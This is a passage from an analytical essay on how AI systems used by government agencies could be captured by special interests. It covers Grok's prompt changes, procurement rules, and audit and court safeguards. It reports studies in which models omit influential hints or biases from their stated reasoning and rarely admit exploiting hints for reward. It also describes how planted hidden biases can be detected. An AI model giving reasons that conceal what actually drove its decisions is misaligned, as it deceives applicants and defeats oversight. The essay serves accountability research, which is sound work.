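The alleged threats in Albania were made against competing companies, which are no safer when software replaces the official. If a gang frightens four of five bidders into withdrawing, an honest AI system will correctly rate the one remaining bid as the best available, and even a complete audit of the model would miss the problem.

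### Grok's changing instructions

Much more is publicly known about changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction would obviously benefit Musk and Trump, but users discovered it only because Grok disclosed its system prompt when asked.

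On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users on the social network X asked about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

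In July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt encouraging it to make "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted the line and apologised, but it attributed the posts to a separate update to the code that ran the bot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. If xAI's explanation is right, someone who read only the published prompt would have missed an important influence on Grok's behaviour.

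Also in July, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and saw it search X for Musk's posts. He found nothing in the system prompt telling it to do this, and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI explained that when users asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction that answers should come from Grok's own analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

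This explanation is plausible, since Lehr and colleagues found that telling a model who made it can change its preferences. It also gives agencies reason to worry, because apparently nobody at xAI had to give an order. A model that knows it works for a particular ministry might search for the minister's speeches before it assesses a permit, and anyone reviewing its standing instructions would find nothing wrong.

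An operator's changes to a model can have broad effects. In a test published in September 2025, *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk had complained publicly that Grok's answers were too left-wing. If the changes were meant to correct that, they had a large effect but also moved some answers the wrong way. An operator who wanted to help one company would probably need a narrower instruction, and would have to test it.

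xAI wasn't acting as a public authority in any of these episodes, so none of them is a case of capture. But governments buy the same models. Less than a week after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Grok's failures on X were easy to notice because many thousands of people could see them and compare examples. An agency sends each decision to one applicant, who may have no way of knowing that last month's applicants received different treatment.

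### When an elected government chooses the values

Instructions from an elected government are harder to judge because the government, unlike Musk, has a right to direct its agencies. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Truth-seeking means that a model should give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

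Vendors can meet the order's neutrality requirement by disclosing the ideological judgments in their models, for instance through system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and they should not have to reveal the model's parameters. National security systems may be exempt. A vendor that breaks the rules, fails to correct the problem and loses the contract must pay for shutting the system down. OMB's memorandum M-26-04 later turned the principles into purchasing rules.

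Supporters of such an order can argue that someone will choose a model's values whether or not the government does. Buyl and colleagues found clear political differences among models from American developers, whom no voter elected. Supporters can add that a government specifying what it wants acts like any other customer, and that it does so in public, for every vendor, and can be voted out. On this view, leaving the choice to a few companies would be closer to capture than having the government make it.

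Critics doubt that the order is neutral. The only ideology it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it calls destructive, so a vendor may conclude that bias in the other direction is less risky. Vendors can't be sure which answers an official will consider ideological, so the safest way to keep the contract may be to please whoever holds office. Since developers often sell much the same model to everyone, changes made to please the government might reach private customers too. Another objection is that an administration may set priorities within a statute but can't legally use a model's values to withhold a benefit the statute guarantees.

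An instruction can be public and still amount to factional control rather than democratic direction. Stigler thought the truck limits he studied served the railroads, even though they were public laws. Since 2023, China has openly required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out. An instruction should also fall within the legal powers of the official who gives it and treat the government's supporters and opponents alike.

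A published instruction that let every applicant supply missing dust measurements later could pass both tests, if the statute allowed it. An instruction that allowed this only for companies on a minister's private list would fail the second test, even if the minister had just won an election.

The executive order does fairly well on legal power, because a government normally may decide what software to buy. Whether it treats political factions equally depends on how agencies enforce it. If an agency dropped a model for insulting the president but kept one that insulted the president's opponents in the same terms, it would be enforcing loyalty to a faction in the name of neutrality. An outsider could check this by swapping the politicians' names in the same questions, if the agency published the examples behind its decision. The result would show unequal treatment but wouldn't by itself show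 capture.

### What developers forbid operators to do

AI developers also limit what operators can tell their models to do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Claude is supposed to treat an operator much like a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted employer. It should generally follow even an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them, for instance by having it deceive them in harmful ways or illegally discriminate against them. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

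The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic reasons that people who tried to take power in the past needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse. In the permit office, Claude's refusal would replace a little of the resistance that disappeared with the forty engineers, but only for abuses far more serious than a lenient permit.

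OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Earlier editions ranked instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules above the operator's instructions and the operator's above the user's. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style and left more to the model's judgment. This may help in situations the rules don't cover, but it could make it harder for an agency to predict which instructions a model will refuse.

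Such limits are more likely to stop an openly corrupt order than a disguised one. A model like the ones behind Diella might well refuse an order to reject every company that hadn't paid a bribe. But the operator could tell it to award 20 extra points to any bidder with a data centre within 50 kilometres of the capital, when only one company had one. This would look like an ordinary technical requirement, and the model couldn't detect that the company had asked for it.

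It is also unclear how far either document applies to models made for governments. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, generally available models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for US national security agencies and said these models refuse less often when working with classified material. OpenAI has offered custom models to national security customers on a limited basis. There seems to be no public account of which parts of the documents these government models follow. A benefits office that buys the standard product is more likely to get the published behaviour, but the documents describe how each developer intends its models to behave, and the developer can revise them. An agency that wants to rely on a particular limit would need to put it in the contract.

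A government can also press a developer to drop its limits on how its AI is used. In early 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. Those who favour democratic direction could object that a private company was overruling an elected government on how to use lawful powers, though people worried about factional control could reply that the company's refusal was one of the few remaining obstacles to it.

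With an open-weight model, the developer can't refuse in this way. An agency that runs the model on its own computers can fine-tune it to remove limits the developer trained into it, without asking permission or telling anyone.

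## Procedural safeguards: records, reasons, public comment and court review

An agency with its own copy of a model can change it in private, but when the agency makes a rule or refuses a permit, U.S. law requires it to keep a record of the evidence and give reasons that outsiders can examine. It must also invite public comment on most new rules and defend its decisions if someone sues. Legislators and judges developed these duties to supervise officials who knew more than they did. The duties are based on assumptions about how people write, read and decide, and some of those assumptions are false for a language model.

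### True reasons and the courts

Under the Supreme Court's two *SEC v. Chenery* rulings of the 1940s, a court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. As Caputo puts it, agencies must give their true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. In "hard look" review, judges also check that the agency considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives, even when they can't tell whether it chose the best one.

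Court review can defeat a powerful industry. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency cancelled a requirement, which carmakers had fought for years, that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would install automatic belts that people could easily detach. In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency had never explained why it didn't just require airbags. The ruling didn't depend on proof that carmakers had captured the agency.

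A false reason is harder to catch, because courts usually refuse to question officials about their thinking. They made an exception when the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, supposedly to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that the secretary had wanted the question before his staff looked for another department to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived, and the question never appeared on the census.

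Two famous cases don't show how often false reasons succeed. Caputo points out that sophisticated officials learn to write documents that survive review whatever their real reasons, and that people often can't report accurately what influenced them. But the duty to give reasons restrains even officials who are unaware of what influenced them. Some bad decisions are very hard to justify on paper, and judges then say that the opinion "won't write". An elaborate false justification also tends to need several people, who leave emails behind. A language model, however, can write a fluent justification for almost any outcome in seconds, without anyone's help.

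### What models leave out of their reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like what *Chenery* requires, since the model produces it before the decision and not in response to a lawsuit. Experimenters test its accuracy by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint toward one answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the experimenters check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

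In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint in the prompt influenced a model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would give that answer.

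*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. The rates also depend on the scoring method. In related work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

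By a cruder count of keywords, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in only about 28.6% of cases in the answer that followed. The letter an applicant receives normally resembles the answer, so it may be the worst place to look for the real reason. An agency that also kept the reasoning would give a court much more evidence to review.

Training can make the problem worse. Young cites another finding by Chen and colleagues, that models which learned to exploit hints for a higher training score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A vendor that trained a benefits system intensively to score well under an agency's scoring rule could unintentionally teach it to use shortcuts that its stated reasons omit.

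*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends written reasoning as an explanation. An explanation that omits a hint can still count as faithful on other measures, the hint can influence the answer through the written steps, and models mention hints more often when they are allowed to reason at greater length. This is a good argument for reading the reasoning, but it is less helpful to someone appealing a refusal, who needs to know about the influence that the explanation omitted.

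In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are closer to administrative decisions than exam questions with hints are. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed between the two versions, it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of responses.

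Both loan decisions would probably survive a hard look, because each relies on a true fact and a legitimate criterion. A court could notice a problem only if it saw the two together.

More deliberation does not reliably make an AI system's decisions fairer. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared decisions on paired cases and found that reasoning removed some unjustified differences but created others, which were about five times as large per pair. It warns against assuming that a decision is fair because it appears to have been deliberated. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a similar model that had not been trained to reason. They found the same number of unstated biases in each, but the biases were not all the same.

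The assumption behind the true-reasons rule is false for the letter and only partly true for the reasoning behind the letter. Caputo suggests requiring each explanation to cite specific evidence, checking the citations against the file, and checking whether the system's behaviour in similar cases fits its claims about what drove a decision. The first two steps would catch invented evidence, but only the third would have caught the loan decisions.

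Court review also depends on somebody suing. If a slanted benefits system costs each of 100,000 claimants $300, they lose $30 million together, but few would hire a lawyer over $300. A class action might solve this if someone first discovers the slant.

Caputo notes that cancelling every decision a flawed system has made could leave millions of people in limbo, including many whom the flaw never affected. Courts may therefore prefer to send the matter back to the agency and leave the old decisions standing. This would spare people who depend on their benefits, but it would also let a company that tampered with a permit system keep every permit it had gained so far. A court could avoid this by reopening only the decisions that favoured the company.

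### Who comments, and who gets results

Public comment can expose a captured agency because it lets the industry's opponents put facts on the record. The agency must respond to significant comments, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored them. But the process is slow. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision to the air-quality standard for fine particles, which changed one number and took three years and 700,000 comments.

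In practice, public comment has often favoured business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, whereas other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) covered 40 rules and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups.

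Part of the explanation is who comments. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that for many rules, no individual citizens or public interest groups do. Even when a charity comments, it may not be independent of its corporate donors. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) found that when charities that had recently received grants from a company commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments. According to Chicago Booth, a recent grant made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor.

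*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, universities 2.4 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These findings complicate the idea that industry wins by overwhelming agencies with evidence.

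Trade associations, which usually speak for business, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, so some companies may rely on their associations to provide evidence. Tran and colleagues also counted citations without measuring their effect on rules. A company could influence a rule without citing anything, for instance if officials expect it to sue. Their findings therefore don't contradict Yackee and Yackee, who compared comments with final rules.

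If the operator told an AI administrator to give weight to cited research, universities might gain influence. But a company can use its own model to add forty citations to a comment in a minute, so the system would also have to check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for.

The duty to respond to comments may lose much of its value if an AI system writes the responses. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. When people write the responses, someone at least has to read the objection and think of an answer. A model can answer 50,000 comments overnight, and its answers would not be evidence that any comment affected the rule.

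When an AI system drafts a rule, the agency or a court's expert can directly test whether a public comment affected it by deleting the comment from the file, having the system draft the rule again several times, and comparing the results. If nothing changes except the acknowledgment of the comment, the comment had no effect on the substance of the rule. That may be proper for a weak comment, but it would be suspicious if the comment contained the only toxicology study in the file.

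### Mass campaigns and AI platforms

Public comment also rests on the assumption that commenting takes some effort, so that 20,000 letters indicate a good deal of real concern. That assumption was already doubtful before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how firms working for the telecom industry filed comments in the names of people who hadn't written them, including some who were dead.

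In the best-documented recent case, Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments.

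A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

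Nobody has shown that AI wrote these emails, despite the headline. CiviClick's chief executive told both the newspaper and Takemura (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*) that the company did not use AI in this campaign, though it offers such tools to clients. It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the sample is so small that the share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

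The emails' effect on the outcome is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people also said they had never sent the comments that a campaign on another platform, Speak4, had submitted in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked for a formal investigation of the two campaigns in their state, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had supported the heater rules.

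AI makes such campaigns harder to spot because it can word every letter differently. Tran and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates from their data, which works on form letters but may not catch 20,000 paraphrases. An AI system that only sorted comments into support and opposition, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's tool does, would report overwhelming opposition.

A better system would group comments by argument, so that 20,000 versions of "electric heaters cost too much" counted as one point that needs an answer. This suits questions of fact better than it suits an elected board, whose members have good reason to care how many constituents are angry.

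For that purpose, Caputo recommends verifying that each commenter is a real person and giving AI-assisted comments appropriate weight rather than excluding them, since AI also helps people who write poorly. The Southern California agency is considering a secure comment portal. Identity checks would have stopped the letters sent in the names of people who never agreed to them, but not the comments from the charities in *Hall of Mirrors*, which were real organisations commenting under their own names.

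### Caputo's three proposals

A larger gap in notice and comment is that it applies only to rules. Adding a line to a system prompt can affect every applicant, as a rule does, but the public may never learn of it. Caputo's proposals, which have not been adopted, would bring such changes under administrative law.

The first is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to the record whenever it relied on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. It would describe what the system decides, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to break it, and how the agency monitors it. It would also list every change to the system, name the officials responsible, and state any limits the vendor places on audits or disclosure. A challenger could go to court over a defect in the dossier, such as a known fault that the agency ignored.

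Caputo's second proposal would require an agency to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effect whenever a model changes materially. A change would count as material if it shifted the approval rate beyond a threshold fixed in advance, altered which factors drive the decisions, affected some groups differently, or replaced the basic design. These requirements are lighter than full notice and comment. The Supreme Court has barred judges from demanding extra procedure when an agency merely reinterprets its rules, but Caputo argues that a material change to a model amends the rule in fact.

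Under the third, deference to audit, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had someone independent verify that it met the audit standards. Agencies that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the audit had missed.

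The proposals would work much better on some of the five channels than on others.

| Channel | Dossier | Fresh process after a material change | Deference to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weak, because agencies often can't find out what a commercial model learned from | Works only if an update visibly shifts decisions | Useful if auditors compare decisions with an outside benchmark |
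| Fine-tuning access | Good for recording who changed the model and when | Works on broad changes but not on a narrow hidden loyalty | Useful if auditors can see the training files |
| Evaluation design | Good, because challengers can dispute the chosen measures | No effect while the system stays the same | Harmful if the test is lenient, because courts will trust it |
| Procurement | Covers audit rights and secrecy, but Caputo's list omits how the vendor earns its money | No effect on the original contract | Little effect if the audit covers only the model |
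| Operator control | Good if the change log includes standing instructions | Strongest here, because one new sentence can change many decisions | Misleading if the instructions change after the audit |

Caputo's examples of entries for the change log are retraining, fine-tuning, new data sources and changes in how the system processes inputs and outputs. An agency should also log changes to the system prompt and to the library of documents that the model draws on, because these are the easiest changes to make.

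An operator can evade the threshold for a material change by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Suppose the threshold is a two-point shift in the approval rate, and an operator makes six changes that each raise the rate by 1.5 points. The rate rises by nine points, but no single change triggers any process. The agency can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last publicly announced version instead of the one just before it. A narrow preference is harder to catch, because if it affects only one application in 10,000, it can't move the overall approval rate by more than 0.01 points.

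### Whether deference makes the auditor worth capturing

If courts defer to audits, special interests have more to gain from capturing the auditor. Suppose a slanted permit system is worth $100 million to an industry, which loses all of it if a court strikes the system down. If a court examining the system afresh would have a 40% chance of striking it down, and a clean audit reduces that to 10%, the audit is worth $30 million to the industry.

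There is some evidence that special interests lobby central reviewers. The White House budget office reviews important federal regulations before agencies issue them. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 of these regulations and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the changes, but it is relevant here because Caputo suggests the same office as one possible place for a central review of high-impact AI systems.

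Caputo would combine several auditors: units inside each agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general, and the central reviewer. A special interest would then have to influence more than one of them, unless they all relied on the same test. The auditors' independence from vendors matters at least as much as their number.

If courts refuse to defer, however, judges who can't evaluate a model might accept the agency's account of it, and agencies would have less reason to commission audits. A reasonable compromise would be for courts to defer only when the challenger's experts have had a chance to test the system. Caputo proposes letting those experts see trade secrets under a court order that limits who else can. A captured auditor could then still pass a bad system, but could not stop other people from examining it.

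The dossier could also become more paperwork that nobody examines closely. Caputo acknowledges that the plan fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. One audit can cover 100,000 decisions, which is a reason for optimism, but frequent updates to the systems could use up much of that saving.

### The same file under another name

An agency can give a saved copy of a model the same file twice, changing only the applicant's identity, whereas an official would remember the first version.

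Suppose an investigator suspects that a permit system favours a cement company, Northgate. The investigator takes 1,000 old applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that one comes from Northgate and the other from an invented competitor, Easton. The system then decides all 2,000.

| | Approved as Easton | Refused as Easton |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as Northgate** | 560 | 42 |
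| **Refused as Northgate** | 18 | 380 |

The 940 files with matching decisions reveal nothing about favouritism. The evidence is in the 60 that flipped. If the name made no difference, chance would split them about evenly, 30 each way. In fact 42 went Northgate's way and 18 went Easton's. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, compares the two numbers:

(42 − 18)² ÷ (42 + 18) = 576 ÷ 60 = 9.6

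A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur by chance roughly 0.3% of the time, which is about the chance of getting at least 42 heads or at least 42 tails in 60 coin tosses. Northgate's approval rate is 60.2% and Easton's is 57.8%. If Northgate files 500 applications a year, the 2.4-point difference gives it about 12 extra permits.

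This also helps the investigator detect false reasons. The 42 letters refusing Easton may each cite a real shortage of dust measurements. But the system approved Northgate despite the same shortage, so the shortage can't be the whole reason for the refusals. The investigator can show this without knowing what happened inside the model.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether this kind of test can find a planted bias. They used a system prompt to make a model favour or disfavour certain attributes without mentioning this in its reasoning. Their method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right every time. This is encouraging for detecting operator control, since an operator could plant a bias in the same way. They also had a language model read 30 sample files and suggest which attributes to vary, so the investigator doesn't have to think of them all.

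The more attributes an agency tests, the more will look suspicious by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of attributes tested. The Northgate result is still significant if the agency tests ten attributes, which makes the threshold 0.5%, but not if it tests 50, which makes it 0.1%. An agency that starts with a short list of companies with something to gain can therefore detect smaller biases than one that tests everything.

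Randomness in the model also hides small biases. If 200 files had flipped instead of 60, with Northgate still ahead by 24, the test would give 576 ÷ 200 = 2.88, which chance could easily produce. Averaging several runs of each version would reduce this noise.

The swap has to hide the company's identity without changing anything else that matters to the decision. An application can reveal a company through its address, its permit history or the consultants who wrote it, so the model may still recognise Northgate if the tester changes only the name. But a new address may put the kiln nearer a school. Arcuschin and colleagues had a second model screen their proposed changes, and it rejected 42% of the attributes because the edits also altered something else.

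To rerun an old decision, the investigator also needs the exact model, system prompt, settings and documents the system used at the time. Testing the current system can't show the effect of an instruction that the operator has since deleted. If the agency rents the model over the internet, the vendor may retire it before the first appeal, so the contract has to require a preserved copy.

Even a clean test on a preserved system would miss some kinds of capture. A random set of 1,000 files may not include the rare kiln design that triggers a hidden loyalty. If a file with that design is included, both versions of it contain the design, so the system would favour both and the test would show no difference between them.

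If the system favoured the whole cement industry, the pairs would still match, because Northgate and Easton would both get permits they shouldn't have. Only an outside benchmark, such as independent engineers' decisions on the same files, could reveal this bias.

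## Safeguards that act on people and structure

Records, comment periods and court review let people check an agency's decisions. Governments also try to keep the decision-makers honest. They limit the gifts officials can accept and the jobs they can take after leaving office, make some officials hard to fire, divide decisions among several people, and protect those who object. These safeguards depend on the decision-maker having a career and colleagues, so when a model decides, each has to apply to someone else or take a different form.

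### Gifts, pay and the revolving door

US federal employees generally may not accept a gift worth more than $20 from a company their agency regulates, or gifts totaling more than $50 from one such company in a year. Good pay also helps, because it gives an official more to lose. But neither measure deals with jobs, which are the most valuable thing a company can lawfully offer an official. Critics call the movement of staff between agencies and industry the "revolving door".

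Some of the best evidence that a future job changes an official's decisions comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

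Several findings count against the explanation that examiners simply admired firms that filed good applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, and the gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions by the same examiner. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

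At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, the prospect of a job may have had the opposite effect. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Damages were 28% higher when a lawyer's later firm was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than in the middle.

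The two results are compatible because a patent firm gains directly when an examiner grants its application, whereas a defence firm wants a lawyer who knows how to win. But the SEC study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a future employer's client by not filing charges. The study also found weaker enforcement on some measures among lawyers based in Washington. Hayes (2015), discussing the study, thought it too limited to support meaningful conclusions.

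Cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials may do after they leave, have had modest results. Senior US officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of anyone else for a year after they leave, but the ban applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found 33 agencies where salaries clustered just below the threshold. It estimates that 49% of regulators in such agencies held their pay down to avoid the ban, each giving up about $6,400. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff.

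The ban did seem to work on people who couldn't avoid it. After it began to apply at the SEC in 2014, attorneys above the threshold brought more enforcement actions. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency across the government by only another 0.5%, partly because more officials would stay below the threshold. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that such bans can discourage talented people from joining an agency.

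Earlier jobs also matter. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that SEC reviewers were less likely to flag errors in a company's accounts if they had previously worked for its auditor.

For an AI administrator, these rules would have to cover contracting officers, engineers and testers. An agency should base its restrictions on access rather than salary, since an engineer could stay under a salary threshold by turning down a pay rise but can't fine-tune a model without access to it. Anyone who could change the model or approve its evaluation would have to wait a year before working for a company with a stake in the model's decisions. Former employees of the vendor couldn't test its system. The agency would have to write these rules into the vendor's contract to cover staff outside the government.

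Banning testers from every later job would probably go too far, because few people can audit a language model, and a tester who hopes to build a reputation has a reason to find real faults. That incentive works only if others can see the findings, so keeping test results secret makes the revolving door more dangerous.

### Fixed terms and protection from removal

Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, to be hard for a president to take over quickly. It has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". An industry that won over a president therefore couldn't count on winning over the commission too. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on removal in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

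In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firings and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The six-justice majority held that the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power, but left open whether some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve, might be different. In a separate ruling that day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had also tried to fire, stay in office while her case continued.

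Chief Justice Roberts argued that the public knows whom to blame when one president is in charge. He added that commissioners who are independent of the president are still subject to politics, since they often become more subservient to Congress. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the president now has far greater power than ever before. Slaughter said that presidents could replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

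The evidence on capture doesn't clearly favour either side. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found the strongest revolving-door incentives in agencies with little supervision by elected officials, which suggests that independence from the president doesn't guarantee independence from industry. But those agencies also deal with high-paying industries, which may explain the incentives instead. And after *Slaughter*, once an interest has persuaded the president, it no longer has to wait for commissioners' terms to end.

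Officials lower in the hierarchy are also losing protection against dismissal. Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule, which an executive order put into effect in June, lets the government dismiss some career officials at will and without the usual appeals. An official who refuses to add a line to a system prompt may therefore have less protection than before.

An operator can replace a model overnight. A modest safeguard would require an agency to announce a replacement 30 days in advance, give its reasons and name the official who ordered it. The agency would also preserve the old version and run both versions on the same cases during those 30 days. Unlike Caputo's trigger for material changes, this rule would cover every replacement, including one that barely changes the approval rate. It would also fit the reasoning in *Slaughter*, because the president could still order any change and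 the public would know whom to blame.

Delaying changes to a model can prolong harm. Suppose a model that decides 100,000 claims a year wrongly refuses 2% of them because of a fault that the vendor can fix today. Waiting 30 days would mean about 164 more wrongful refusals (100,000 × 0.02 × 30 ÷ 365). Agencies would need an exception for urgent repairs, but an operator could then call every change urgent. One solution is to let an urgent change take effect immediately but expire after 30 days unless the agency publishes evidence that it was necessary.

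A stronger rule might allow replacement only for a proven fault, much as the FTC's statute did for commissioners. But a vendor could easily abuse such a rule to keep a contract, and an outgoing government could use it to install a model that favors that government's priorities and that its successor could not remove. Worst of all, the rule would protect a model with a hidden loyalty, because the agency would have to prove the loyalty before replacing it.

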